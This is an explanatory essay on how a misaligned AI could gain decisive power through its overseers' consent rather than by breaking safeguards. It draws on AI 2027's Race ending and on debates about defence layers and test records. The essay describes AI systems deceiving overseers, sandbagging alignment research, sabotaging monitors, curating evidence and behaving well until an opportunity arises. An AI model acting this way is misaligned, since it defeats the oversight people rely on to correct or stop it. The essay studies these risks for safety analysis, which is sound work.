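# How a misaligned AI could gain power with its overseers' consent

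## What it means for an AI to be given power

Developers train modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems rather than writing out how they will behave. Each system is a large neural network, a mathematical model with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on huge amounts of text and then on scored tasks, which changes the numbers until the scores are high. They can also write rules and train the system to follow them, but they cannot yet look inside the finished network to confirm that it learned to follow them. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and overseers did not intend and would reject if they understood them. It need not be conscious or hostile.

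The overseers of an AI system are the people and institutions entitled to direct it, limit it or shut it down: the developer and its board, customers, regulators and governments. They rely on safeguards, which are measures intended to stop the system from doing harm. Some are technical, such as monitoring software or limits on which computers the system can reach. Others are institutional, such as audits or a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

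An AI takeover has happened when AI systems hold decisive power, however they got it, and humans can no longer take it back. A government that lets an AI system run its tax office has handed over some power, but it can still change its mind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this point about delegation in general. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when none of these gives people a realistic way to take the power back.

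In the consent route, a misaligned AI obtains decisive power through permissions its overseers give, without overcoming a safeguard. Many accounts of takeover instead involve a breakout, in which the system steals a password, copies itself to an outside computer or disables its monitor. The consent route has three steps. First, the system earns trust, mostly by doing useful work well. Its overseers then grant it authority to decide or act where a person did before. Finally, when warning signs appear, the overseers explain them away and leave the authority in place. A warning sign is an observation that is more likely if a system is misaligned than if it is not, but it doesn't prove misalignment, so the overseers can nearly always find a harmless explanation. The steps repeat because a system that keeps its authority goes on doing useful work, which brings more trust and larger grants of authority.

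### The Race ending of *AI 2027*

The running example here is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story that imagines month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might build AI systems far more capable than people. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. The story has two endings, which diverge at a single committee vote. Humans remain in control in the Slowdown ending but lose control in the Race ending.

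By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a fairly narrow area. Elsewhere, claims that only looked honest scored as well as honest ones. OpenBrain has already put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, a natural choice given that Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and Chinese spies are trying to steal the company's models. Agent-4 also has significant control over the company's daily operation.

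Then evidence against Agent-4 starts to appear. Agent-3, the older model that tests it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, which suggests that Agent-4 may have been deliberately doing that work badly. Interpretability probes, which read a network's internal activity roughly as an EEG reads a brain's, detect Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. OpenBrain's alignment team has also produced fairly clear evidence that if a model were working against the company, the company's tests would not reveal it and its training would not fix it. None of this proves that Agent-4 is such a model, because the probes give false alarms and each anomaly on its own could be the ordinary odd behavior of an AI.

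The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Leadership hesitates, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is two months behind. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry, and the government joins company leaders on a new Oversight Committee. The worried researchers tell the committee that if it keeps trusting Agent-4, there is a serious chance the AI will take over. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive proposes a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining and a change to the written rules remove the warning signs but not the misalignment.

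After the vote, Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5, which it builds to protect and extend Agent-4's position. In November, OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company. Agent-5 can predict which evidence would alarm the committee and which would reassure it, and it supplies the reassuring kind. The committee doesn't need much persuading, because it already thinks things are probably fine and nothing bad has happened since the vote. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy over datacentres, product development, lobbying and military research.

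In December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress gain direct access to Agent-5, and almost all of them consult it for hours every day. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the armed forces that China is building terrifying AI-designed weapons and promises a defence within months, and commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In the middle of that year, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always give it.

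The scenario places the point of no return before most of this. December 2027 was, in retrospect, "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Until then, people could probably still have shut Agent-5 down, so it avoided an open coup and worked through existing institutions. No event marks the moment, which comes when the economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and the people who warned about earlier disasters that never came have lost their audience. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a treaty that replaces them both with a joint successor, which inherits their aims. In 2030 the successor gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and some months later it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

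This scenario cannot show that any real system will acquire hidden aims, or that a real committee would vote as this one does. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people, but Kokotajlo and Lifland say that "much of this is guesswork", and the scenario compares forecasting the strategy of superhuman systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. When the team published, 2027 was their single most likely date, and their median estimates were somewhat later. The assumption of one dominant company is also out of date. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind. If a two-month lead was enough to sway the committee, a one-month lead would make a pause even harder to defend.

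The Race ending also involves more than consent, since Agent-4 lies about its research, Agent-5 sabotages the monitoring system, and the story ends in mass killing. But Agent-5 can sabotage the monitoring because it largely designed it, and the killing comes years after people lost the means to resist. *AI 2027* claims that the plot would hold even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is easier to believe than a machine that can talk anyone into anything, though the plot still needs a system that can hide its aims for years from people looking for them.

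### Seizure, grant and erosion

The consent route has two neighbours, and accounts of AI risk often run them together.

| | Power seized against safeguards | Power granted to a misaligned AI | Influence eroded with no scheming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How control moves | The system breaks or evades a limit | Overseers give it permissions | Firms, states and individuals replace human work and judgement because AI is cheaper or better |
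| Aims of the system | Misaligned | Misaligned, and the overseers do not realise it | Possibly harmless in every single system |
| What monitoring picks up | A breach, if it works | An authorised action | Normal business |
| Would aligning each system solve it? | Yes | Yes | No |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) deals with the right-hand column. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Labour receives around 60% of US national output, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. If AI does the work, pays the taxes and staffs the security forces, institutions no longer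 depend on people and lose their main reason to care what people want. The paper compares such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Competition pushes firms and governments in this direction, because those that insist on human oversight fall behind those that do not.

To the people living through it, erosion could look much like the consent route, with a growing economy, leaders who defer to AI advice, and formal institutions that carry on. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the AI with one that has the aims its overseers intended. This would remove most of the danger in *AI 2027* but not in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the danger comes from what people stop doing. A real case could easily involve both, and a misaligned system would gain power more easily if erosion had already left leaders in the habit of deciding nothing without advice.

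The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, draws a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they trust the systems too much or because the decisions have become too fast and complex to follow. When an AI gains power with its overseers' consent, both can happen at once, because the overseers are passive while the system may be quietly working to keep them that way.

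### When an AI's power costs people theirs

The simple argument that more power for AI systems means less for people confuses two senses of "power", as *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) shows. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. When a researcher finds a cure for cancer, both the researcher and the patients gain power-to, so one party can have more of it without another having less. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Even this need not disempower anyone. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, and does so with the players' consent and for their good.

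On Bales's account, people lose out in three ways, which need not occur together. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life from day to day. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. In the Race ending, most diseases have cures in 2029 and people receive a luxurious basic income, so hardly anyone is incapacitated, but humanity is already disenfranchised.

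The example of the coach also helps show what is wrong with consent to a misaligned AI. Bales takes two tests of legitimate power-over from the philosopher Amy Allen. The first is whether the holder uses the power for the benefit of the people under it, and the second is only whether those people benefit. A misaligned AI that behaves well fails the first test but passes the second for as long as being useful suits its aims. Overseers can see whether they are benefiting, but they have to infer the AI's purpose.

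How far disempowerment would go depends on facts nobody yet knows. The radical forms are most plausible if AI systems have long-term, large-scale goals, because a system with a modest goal has little reason to steer civilisation. Some of the arguments also assume that the AI would gain more by force than by trade. Bales also lists the claim that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. He considers the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative and leans towards scepticism about takeover.

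### Grades of consent

Overseers' consent can be more or less informed. It is informed when they understand what they are handing over and what kind of system will receive it. Informed consent to giving a misaligned AI power is almost a contradiction, because overseers would by definition reject the AI's aims if they understood them. At most, they can know about the risk and choose to accept it. The six members of the Oversight Committee who vote to continue do roughly this, since they have heard the researchers' case.

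Consent is uninformed when overseers lack facts that would have changed their decision, even if nobody deliberately misled them. In August 2027 of the scenario, the President wonders whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks, and OpenBrain assures him that its systems are thoroughly tested and fully obedient. The company could believe this and still be wrong. Consent obtained by deception is worse because someone created the false belief to get permission. For example, Agent-5 uses hand-picked evidence to win autonomy.

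Overseers may also consent under competitive pressure. They may see the danger quite well but expect to be worse off if they refuse, because a rival will not refuse. This pressure can accompany any of the other grades of consent. When the committee votes, it is informed about the risk, wrong about the system and afraid of DeepCent.

The grades matter because they call for different remedies. Better testing and disclosure help when overseers would otherwise decide in ignorance. They help much less against deception if the system can shape the results, in which case overseers need evidence from a source it cannot influence. Neither remedy does much for a committee that knows the risk and believes it has to continue. An agreement with the rival could help there. In the Race ending, China offers one with large concessions, and the President turns it down.

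Permission obtained by deception may be morally no better than theft, since a person who signs because of a lie has not agreed to much, but it is harder for safeguards to detect. An access control compares each action with a list of permissions and blocks or reports whatever is not on the list. A stolen password or a disabled monitor leaves a mismatch that somebody may find. If the overseers change the list themselves, there is no mismatch and no alarm goes off. The system may have broken a rule earlier, by lying in a report, but nobody breaks one at the moment of transfer.

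Overseers also respond differently to a break-in than to an AI they have given power. A break-in happens at an identifiable time, and overseers often have a plan for what to do next. Officials in *AI 2027* have such a plan. In August they agree on an emergency shutdown for datacentres where anything suspicious turns up. Suspicious things turn up within weeks, and the matter goes to a committee. Once the committee has voted to keep Agent-4 running, shutting it down would mean that the people in charge reverse their own recent decision, on evidence they have already judged too weak.

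### An older idea

These ideas predate ChatGPT by more than three years. In March 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which opens by doubting the common picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. The essay describes two other processes. In one, AI makes society very good at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as profit or reported crime, until those measures no longer track what people care about. Kulveit and colleagues later described a similar process.

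The other process concerns systems that seek influence. Training favors systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence will try to score well in order to be deployed. If overseers give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Christiano expected that such systems would at first mostly make themselves useful and look harmless, for example by giving reasonable policy advice so that people consult them more. He thought the most likely outcome was violent, with a war or disaster setting off a chain of automation failures. He also described quieter "bloodless revolutions", in which leaders of automated armies and bureaucracies may one day find that their orders have no effect, although their formal authority is intact.

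Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that this kind of language is misleading. He argued that AI systems end up controlling military force that humans cannot overcome, whatever the route, and that readers should be told so. Christiano conceded that he had understated the end state but maintained that the ignored order was an accurate picture. He said he had emphasized the earlier period because the chance to act is long gone by the time robot armies are killing people. In the same exchange, he gave his median forecast that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

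He discussed irreversibility again in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. If people had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. By then, most of those doing anything in the world would be AI systems opposed to undoing it.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described what he considered the single most likely path to catastrophe, which starts with very wide deployment before anything goes wrong. AI systems run factories and investment firms, write most code, would fight any war, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He did not regard this as bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems could eventually take over if they acted together, but those futures are good because people waited until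 they had grounds for confidence that the systems would not try. A single system that misbehaves is generally not a problem in that world, because other systems would oppose it or report it to people. He worried that systems built in similar ways, including those that do the monitoring, might share the same fault. He described his conclusions as speculative and put the probability of this kind of catastrophe at "tens of percent" rather than calling it very likely.

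## The argument that a misaligned AI must defeat every safety gain

In Christiano's optimistic futures, one misbehaving AI system does little harm because other systems oppose it or report it to people. Several writers have made a more general argument against takeover based on similar hopes. They expect capable but weaker AI systems to come first, and people to use them to produce safety gains, which are improvements in safeguards, in society's defences against attack, or in alignment methods (the techniques developers use to give a system the aims they intend). Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would arrive only after a long run of these gains. If it were misaligned, it would have to defeat every one of them, and an attacker that has to succeed many times will probably fail at least once.

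The argument is appealing largely because it doesn't require anyone to have solved alignment. The superintelligence can be hostile and brilliant, and each defence can be flawed, as long as there are enough defences and they fail for different reasons.

### A hardened world

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) gives a detailed version of this argument. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its last step, the release of biological weapons. He objects that the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters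 by then.

He would defend against biological attack by combining modest improvements whose effects multiply. Cleaner indoor air might cut airborne transmission by a factor of four, quick automatic testing so infected people can stay home by a factor of three, and a general boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Measles would be a close call, since each case is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, and an engineered germ could be more contagious. But he would also have machines continuously read genetic material from the environment, which would make it hard for any new germ to spread worldwide unnoticed.

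Buterin expects defenders to win in computer security too. A superhuman bug-finder favours attackers only until software developers have one as well and can find the bugs before they release the code. He admits that this is more optimistic than mainstream opinion among security experts, and his evidence that bug rates are falling is a trend line from a survey compiled by an AI tool. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and run on their own devices, and he thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and other key decision-makers to have them.

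These measures might deter a system that already holds a powerful position if they gave its attack a high chance of even partial failure, though he does not claim they would make an attack harmless. His hopes also depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security without all being puppets of the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Only the second condition is purely a matter of force, because a government can make itself a puppet by buying all its security from one supplier, and people who see no need for a defence will not build it.

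Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world of 200 years ago, but today it is a poor pariah state. Barak accepts that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed. But if many actors have superintelligence, he expects humanity to survive as long as more intelligence is used for defence than for attack.

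In the same essay, Barak questions the order of events that the argument assumes. He sees no reason to expect a gap between the first AI that can do expert safety research alone and the wide deployment of powerful AI. He expects that by the time such an AI arrives, society will already depend on AI in places where it could do huge harm. Known improvements also spread slowly. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for detecting tampering with files, in 1996, and many systems still used it in 2020. If Barak is right, overseers will grant AIs authority many times before the safety gains meant to protect them are in place.

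### Help from earlier AI systems

Buterin and Barak mostly discuss defences around a misaligned system. Others hope that earlier AI will make later AI less likely to be misaligned at all. The philosopher William MacAskill made this argument in 2025 against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt. MacAskill regards takeover as a serious danger and has put the risk at between 1% and 10%, but he rejects the book's near-certainty, which he thinks relies on a sudden jump to godlike ability. His best guess is that once AI does all AI research, each year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at the current pace, though he gives a 10–20% chance to something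 much faster.

On that guess, people would have some time with AI systems of roughly human ability. They could use them for alignment research, restrict them while they work, and pay misaligned ones to cooperate. A system that values each extra unit of resources less than the last might prefer a dependable salary to a gamble on taking over the world. MacAskill wants to try everything that helps a little, and asks how anyone can be confident that the combination would fall short. But a salary is a weaker incentive when a system can gain power with its overseers' consent, because it can do its job and collect the salary while still being in line for promotion.

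Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has the more specific hope that developers may never need to align a superintelligence themselves. They would need to align only a system just capable enough to take over human safety research, which could then align its successor, and so on. In a model he warns is very crude, he supposes that a company devotes 5% of its resources to preventing takeover. By default, he gives a 40% chance that the first AI able to take over safety research would be scheming, that is, pretending to be aligned while working towards other aims. Well-directed effort might cut this to about 15%. If the system is honest and also has good enough judgement for the job, he gives about an 80% chance that it and its successors could keep alignment ahead of growing capabilities.

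Greenblatt's assumption about a scheming system matters more here than any of these percentages. If the system is scheming when people hand over the safety work, he counts humanity as having lost immediately, because the race would force a quick handover. In his model, then, a scheming AI does not have to defeat its predecessors' safety gains one by one, because people give it the job of producing the next ones.

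Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the same book, argues that its pessimism depends on AI leaping from subhuman to superhuman, a premise it barely defends. Yudkowsky denies that his case needs this. Collier replies that people get more than one attempt if progress is continuous. She adds that even believers in *AI 2027* expect several competing systems to become more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years, which leaves plenty of chances to catch them. In *AI 2027*, however, people catch Agent-4 and then vote to keep using it.

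### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that real events would probably be messier than one clean strike, that careful preparation could foil any particular plan of attack, and that building a single dominant AI is a bad idea. But he questions who would do the preparing, because in the Race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can supply the loyal assistants that Buterin wants to give decision-makers. He imagines the leading companies spending 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors, after which almost all new technology comes from misaligned systems. DeepCent's AI may be strong enough to check what Agent-5 tells the American government, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese adviser anyway.

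Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued more generally that the defensive technologies in this story would all come from AI, and that the best AIs would be allied with each other. If one of those technologies would hinder them, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Whether their overseers would notice is disputed. More companies would not clearly help, because even hundreds of them would train AI with similar methods on similar data.

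Yudkowsky doubts that the defences would arrive in time even without sabotage. In the same discussion, he asked where the AI was that could talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. One missing product is weak evidence about how governments would respond to a threat to everyone's lives, but it fits the slow adoption that Barak describes and counts against the assumption that defensive uses of AI will keep up automatically.

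Kokotajlo then argues that even with good defences, the situation is "pretty grim for humanity" if the first superintelligence is deceptive but the company that built it and the US government trust it. France, for example, might have a power grid and networks that no AI can hack, but it would still have to beat an enormous force of robots and drones, produced by the world's two largest economies with their governments' approval.

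Kokotajlo's pessimism depends heavily on company leaders trusting their AI. When Lukas Finnveden, another participant, pressed him on what a determined company could do, Kokotajlo granted that the situation would be different if a firm's entire staff wanted defences and distrusted its AI. He had been picturing leaders who trust the system and worry about China, terrorists and competitors, with perhaps a few suspicious employees lower down.

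### Rivals and slow construction

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, is more hopeful. He thinks an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned leader would still have time to organise a defence, because factories, robots and power stations take years to build, even with superhuman planning. Even one developer solving alignment could then make the world much safer, and he takes this as a reason not to merge AI companies into a single national project. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag is probably too long when AI is improving itself. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning a system to delay a company by more than three months.

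If a misaligned system had to build an army in secret, slow construction would give people more time to discover it. But when overseers build the army themselves and hand over the controls as each part is finished, there is no secret to discover. The delay then helps only if somebody uses it to reconsider, or if an aligned rival gives them a reason to.

Finnveden suggests that rival misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, might also join together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replies that any one of them could inform on the others in exchange for a reward. People would be attractive partners because they have courts and contracts, while the conspirators would be relying on promises from known liars. Finnveden favours trying such deals, but he thinks it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer a large share of future resources,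 even if that would prevent a takeover. He also expects that people would at some point be unable to judge which faction was telling the truth.

That last problem is serious for anyone who relies on rival AIs. An informer is useful only if overseers believe it over the system they already trust, which has done years of good work for them and can accuse the informer in return. Davidson hopes some evidence would still be clear enough for people to assess, such as proof that a system tried to copy itself to an outside computer. But a system that gains power with its overseers' consent may never have done anything so obvious.

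### The arithmetic of being let in

In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the unusual complaint that the AI in the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has to work too hard. He expects that people will probably put the AI in charge themselves, without it having to push them. A short calculation shows how much this possibility changes the argument from safety gains.

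Suppose a capable misaligned system already exists, and that it must beat *n* layers of defence. It beats each layer with probability *q*, and whether one layer fails has no bearing on the others. Its chance of beating them all is *q*ⁿ. Now let *g* be the probability that overseers grant it enough authority that it no longer needs to beat the layers. With probability 1 − *g* they don't, and it has to try force. Its total chance is

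*g* + (1 − *g*)*q*ⁿ

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *g* or *q*. They assume that each layer fails 30% of the time. The first row shows the original argument, in which a grant is impossible.

| Assumptions | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Five layers, no chance of a grant | 0.24% |
| Five layers, 10% chance of a grant | 10.2% |
| Six layers, 10% chance of a grant | 10.1% |
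| Five layers, 5% chance of a grant | 5.2% |

A sixth layer removes 70% of the remaining risk from force but lowers the total only from 10.2% to 10.1%. No number of layers could bring the total below 10%, because they don't stop a system that overseers let in. Halving *g*, the chance of a grant, roughly halves the total. The layers are still worth having, because without them the system could succeed by force and would not need anyone's trust. But once force is unlikely, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance of a grant.

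The calculation overstates the protection the layers give, because it treats them as independent. If one family of AI systems designed the air sensors, checked the software and advised the ministers, one hidden fault could disable all three layers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared fault disables all five layers, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance of success by force then rises from 0.24% to 5.2%, and the total chance of success, with a 10% chance of a grant, rises to 14.7%. Demski's point about similar training data and Kokotajlo's prediction that the companies will merge are both reasons to expect shared faults.

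The system's chances of beating each layer should be multiplied together only when the layers block the same route to power, so that it has to beat them all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for stringing together unlikely events until the odds became very long. Mowshowitz answers that the AI in their story tries several paths and keeps backups, so one failure does not stop it. If five independent defences each guard a different route, and the system has a 30% chance of beating each one, its chance of beating at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

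Yudkowsky supposes that developers test their safety measures on weak systems and that a third of the measures then fail on dangerous systems, which he thinks is enough to kill everyone. One reply from critics was that the measures should back each other up. If several monitors watch a system and only one catches it misbehaving, people can still switch it off. One monitor is enough for detection, but the reply assumes that people will act on its alarm when all the others show nothing wrong.

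### Do safety gains make a grant less likely?

Some safety gains clearly could keep a misaligned AI from gaining power. If researchers learn to detect misaligned aims, overseers can refuse authority to the systems that have them. But a safety gain may also reassure overseers, who then grant authority more freely.

Suppose that, without any good test, overseers would give decisive authority to a misaligned system 10% of the time. Researchers then develop a test that catches half of all misaligned systems. If overseers are no more willing than before to trust a system that passes, *g* falls to 5%. If they trust the test so much that they give authority to 30% of the misaligned systems that pass, *g* rises to 15%. In general, a test that catches a share *d* of misaligned systems lowers *g* only if overseers' willingness to trust a system that passes grows by less than a factor of 1/(1 − *d*).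 That factor is 2 for a test that catches half of misaligned systems and 10 for one that catches 90%. Better detection can therefore lower *g* substantially, but the test has to be about as good as overseers think it is.

Defences such as air filters and secure software, by contrast, provide no information about what an AI wants, but they could still make overseers less careful. A government that believes it can survive a misaligned AI has less reason to check whether an AI is misaligned before connecting it to something important. In the example with five layers, adding a sixth would do more harm than good if it made overseers even 0.2 percentage points more likely to grant decisive authority. That figure depends on invented numbers and isn't an estimate for real defences, but it illustrates how a small increase in overseers' confidence can cancel the benefit of another layer when there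 are already several.

### Two meanings of "defeat"

A defender of the argument might answer that human caution is itself a safeguard. On this view, an AI that gains power with its overseers' consent has still defeated a safeguard by winning their trust.

This answer changes the meaning of "defeat". In the narrow sense, a system defeats a safeguard when it overcomes it despite its operators' efforts, for example by cracking a password or disabling a monitor. In that sense, a misaligned AI does not have to defeat every safety gain, because overseers can change the AI's permissions themselves.

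In the broad sense, a system defeats a safeguard whenever it gains power that the safeguard was meant to deny it. The claim that a misaligned AI must defeat every safeguard is then true by definition, but it gives no reason to think that takeover is hard, since a single decision can defeat 20 safeguards at once. The original argument got that reason from the narrow sense, in which each defeat is a separate feat that might fail.

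A thief who breaks into a bank at night has to get past the guard, the alarm and the vault door. If the bank hires him as its manager, he can walk past the guard, and he has the alarm code and the key to the vault. He arguably defeated the bank's caution in hiring, perhaps by lying at his interview. But it would be wrong to estimate his chances by multiplying the difficulty of the interview by the difficulty of the vault, because the job came with the key.

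The conclusion still fails if its defender counts caution as one extra layer. If the system had to win trust and also beat the five other layers, its chance of success would be *g* × *q*⁵, about 0.02%. But a system that wins enough trust no longer has to beat the other layers, so its chance remains 10.2%, more than 400 times as high.

Deception makes the boundary less clear, because a system that fools developers' tests for hidden aims has defeated a safeguard even in the narrow sense. Someone defending the argument can count every such test that the system must pass before it is granted power, but not the defences that the grant would open. People may also give some misaligned systems authority without seriously testing them first.

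### What a defender can still say

The best remaining reply is that earlier AI might improve alignment methods and so help prevent a misaligned system. The formula leaves this out because it assumes the system is already misaligned. The overall risk is the formula's result multiplied by the probability of misalignment. If Greenblatt is right that good work could cut the chance of scheming from 40% to about 15%, the risk of a misaligned AI being granted power falls in the same proportion as the risk of it taking power by force. Physical defenses such as air filters can't have this effect. This reply also differs from the argument about a hardened world because it depends on people getting alignment mostly right, which hardening was supposed to make unnecessary.

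Defenders can also point out that *g* depends on how society distributes authority. An AI that runs one company, or even one country's army, does not control everyone else's. Suppose decisive power required separate grants from three governments, each with a 30% chance of making the mistake on its own. If they judged independently, the chance that all three made it would be under 3%. Buterin's case for the consent route is most useful here, because local control of security and a variety of AI suppliers would make it harder to hand over everything in one decision. But if the governments rely on the same company's test results, or if two of them follow the first because they fear falling behind, the chance that all three make the mistake rises back towards 30%.

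Finally, a system needs more authority to take over a hardened world. Control of one large laboratory might be enough where defences are poor, but where they are good the system would also need control of the sensors, the software updates and the security forces, and overseers would have more chances to refuse. The formula omits this benefit because *g* is held fixed as layers are added. The benefit is smaller if the company that supplies the AI also supplies and operates the defences, because a government that buys them has already granted much of that authority.

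## What a record of good behaviour proves

Overseers can't observe an AI's aims directly, so whether they give it more authority depends largely on its track record in tests and in use. In many fields, a good record is a sound basis for trust. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of cars. A crash test gives a good idea of what would happen in a real crash, and faulty steering will probably show up on a quiet road before anyone drives the car in heavy traffic.

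Tests work for cars because a car has the same faults whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI's record deserves the same trust only if whatever would make the system misbehave later would also make it misbehave during the tests. Only some kinds of misalignment meet this condition, and overseers may not know which kind they face.

### Five hundred clean tests

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its odds form,

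odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds here compare misalignment with alignment, so a 10% chance of misalignment means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the system is misaligned, divided by its probability if the system is aligned. If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind.

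Suppose that before testing a new system, overseers think it is 90% likely to be aligned, 5% likely to be misaligned and careless, and 5% likely to be misaligned and patient. A careless system has a 1% chance of visibly misbehaving in each test, while a patient one never misbehaves in a test because it is waiting for a better opportunity. For simplicity, suppose also that an aligned system passes every test.

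The system then passes 500 tests in a row. A careless system would have a 0.7% chance of doing so (0.99⁵⁰⁰), while a patient one would be certain to. Since the two types were equally likely, a misaligned system had about a 50.3% chance of a clean record, compared with 100% for an aligned one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.503. The odds of misalignment fall from 0.111 to 0.056, and the probability from 10% to about 5.3%.

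Further testing barely helps. The table shows the chance that the system is misaligned after different numbers of clean tests, under three assumptions about how many misaligned systems are patient.

| Clean tests | Half are patient | One in ten is patient | None are patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 500 | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.07% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 1.1% | practically 0 |

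The first 500 tests nearly rule out carelessness. After that, almost all the remaining risk comes from patient systems, which no number of such tests can reveal. Overseers who forget that patient systems are possible will use the right-hand column and put the risk at 0.07%, when under the original assumptions it is more than 70 times higher.

A perfect record can even count against a system. Suppose aligned systems make an innocent mistake that looks like misbehaviour once in every 1,000 tests, while patient systems are careful enough to avoid such mistakes. After 5,000 clean tests, the chance of misalignment would be 89%, because an aligned system would almost certainly have made a mistake by then. Real patient systems would presumably make innocent mistakes too, so this figure is probably unrealistic. Karnofsky describes a similar case in professional cycling. Lance Armstrong won the Tour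 de France seven times while the authorities caught many of his competitors doping, and he seemed unusually clean. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had led the most sophisticated doping programme the sport had ever seen.

### The rule of three

If a system passes *n* independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. This is because a system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* trials, and that chance drops to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3.

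After 500 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, an assistant that handles a million tasks a day would fail 6,000 times a day. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, testers would need about three million clean tests.

The rule also applies only to conditions like those the testers sampled. If they sampled ordinary programming tasks, the bound does not cover a day on which the system runs the company's security and nobody could stop it. A system that waits for such a day before misbehaving has a failure rate of zero in tests, so the bound is correct but offers no protection against what the system does then.

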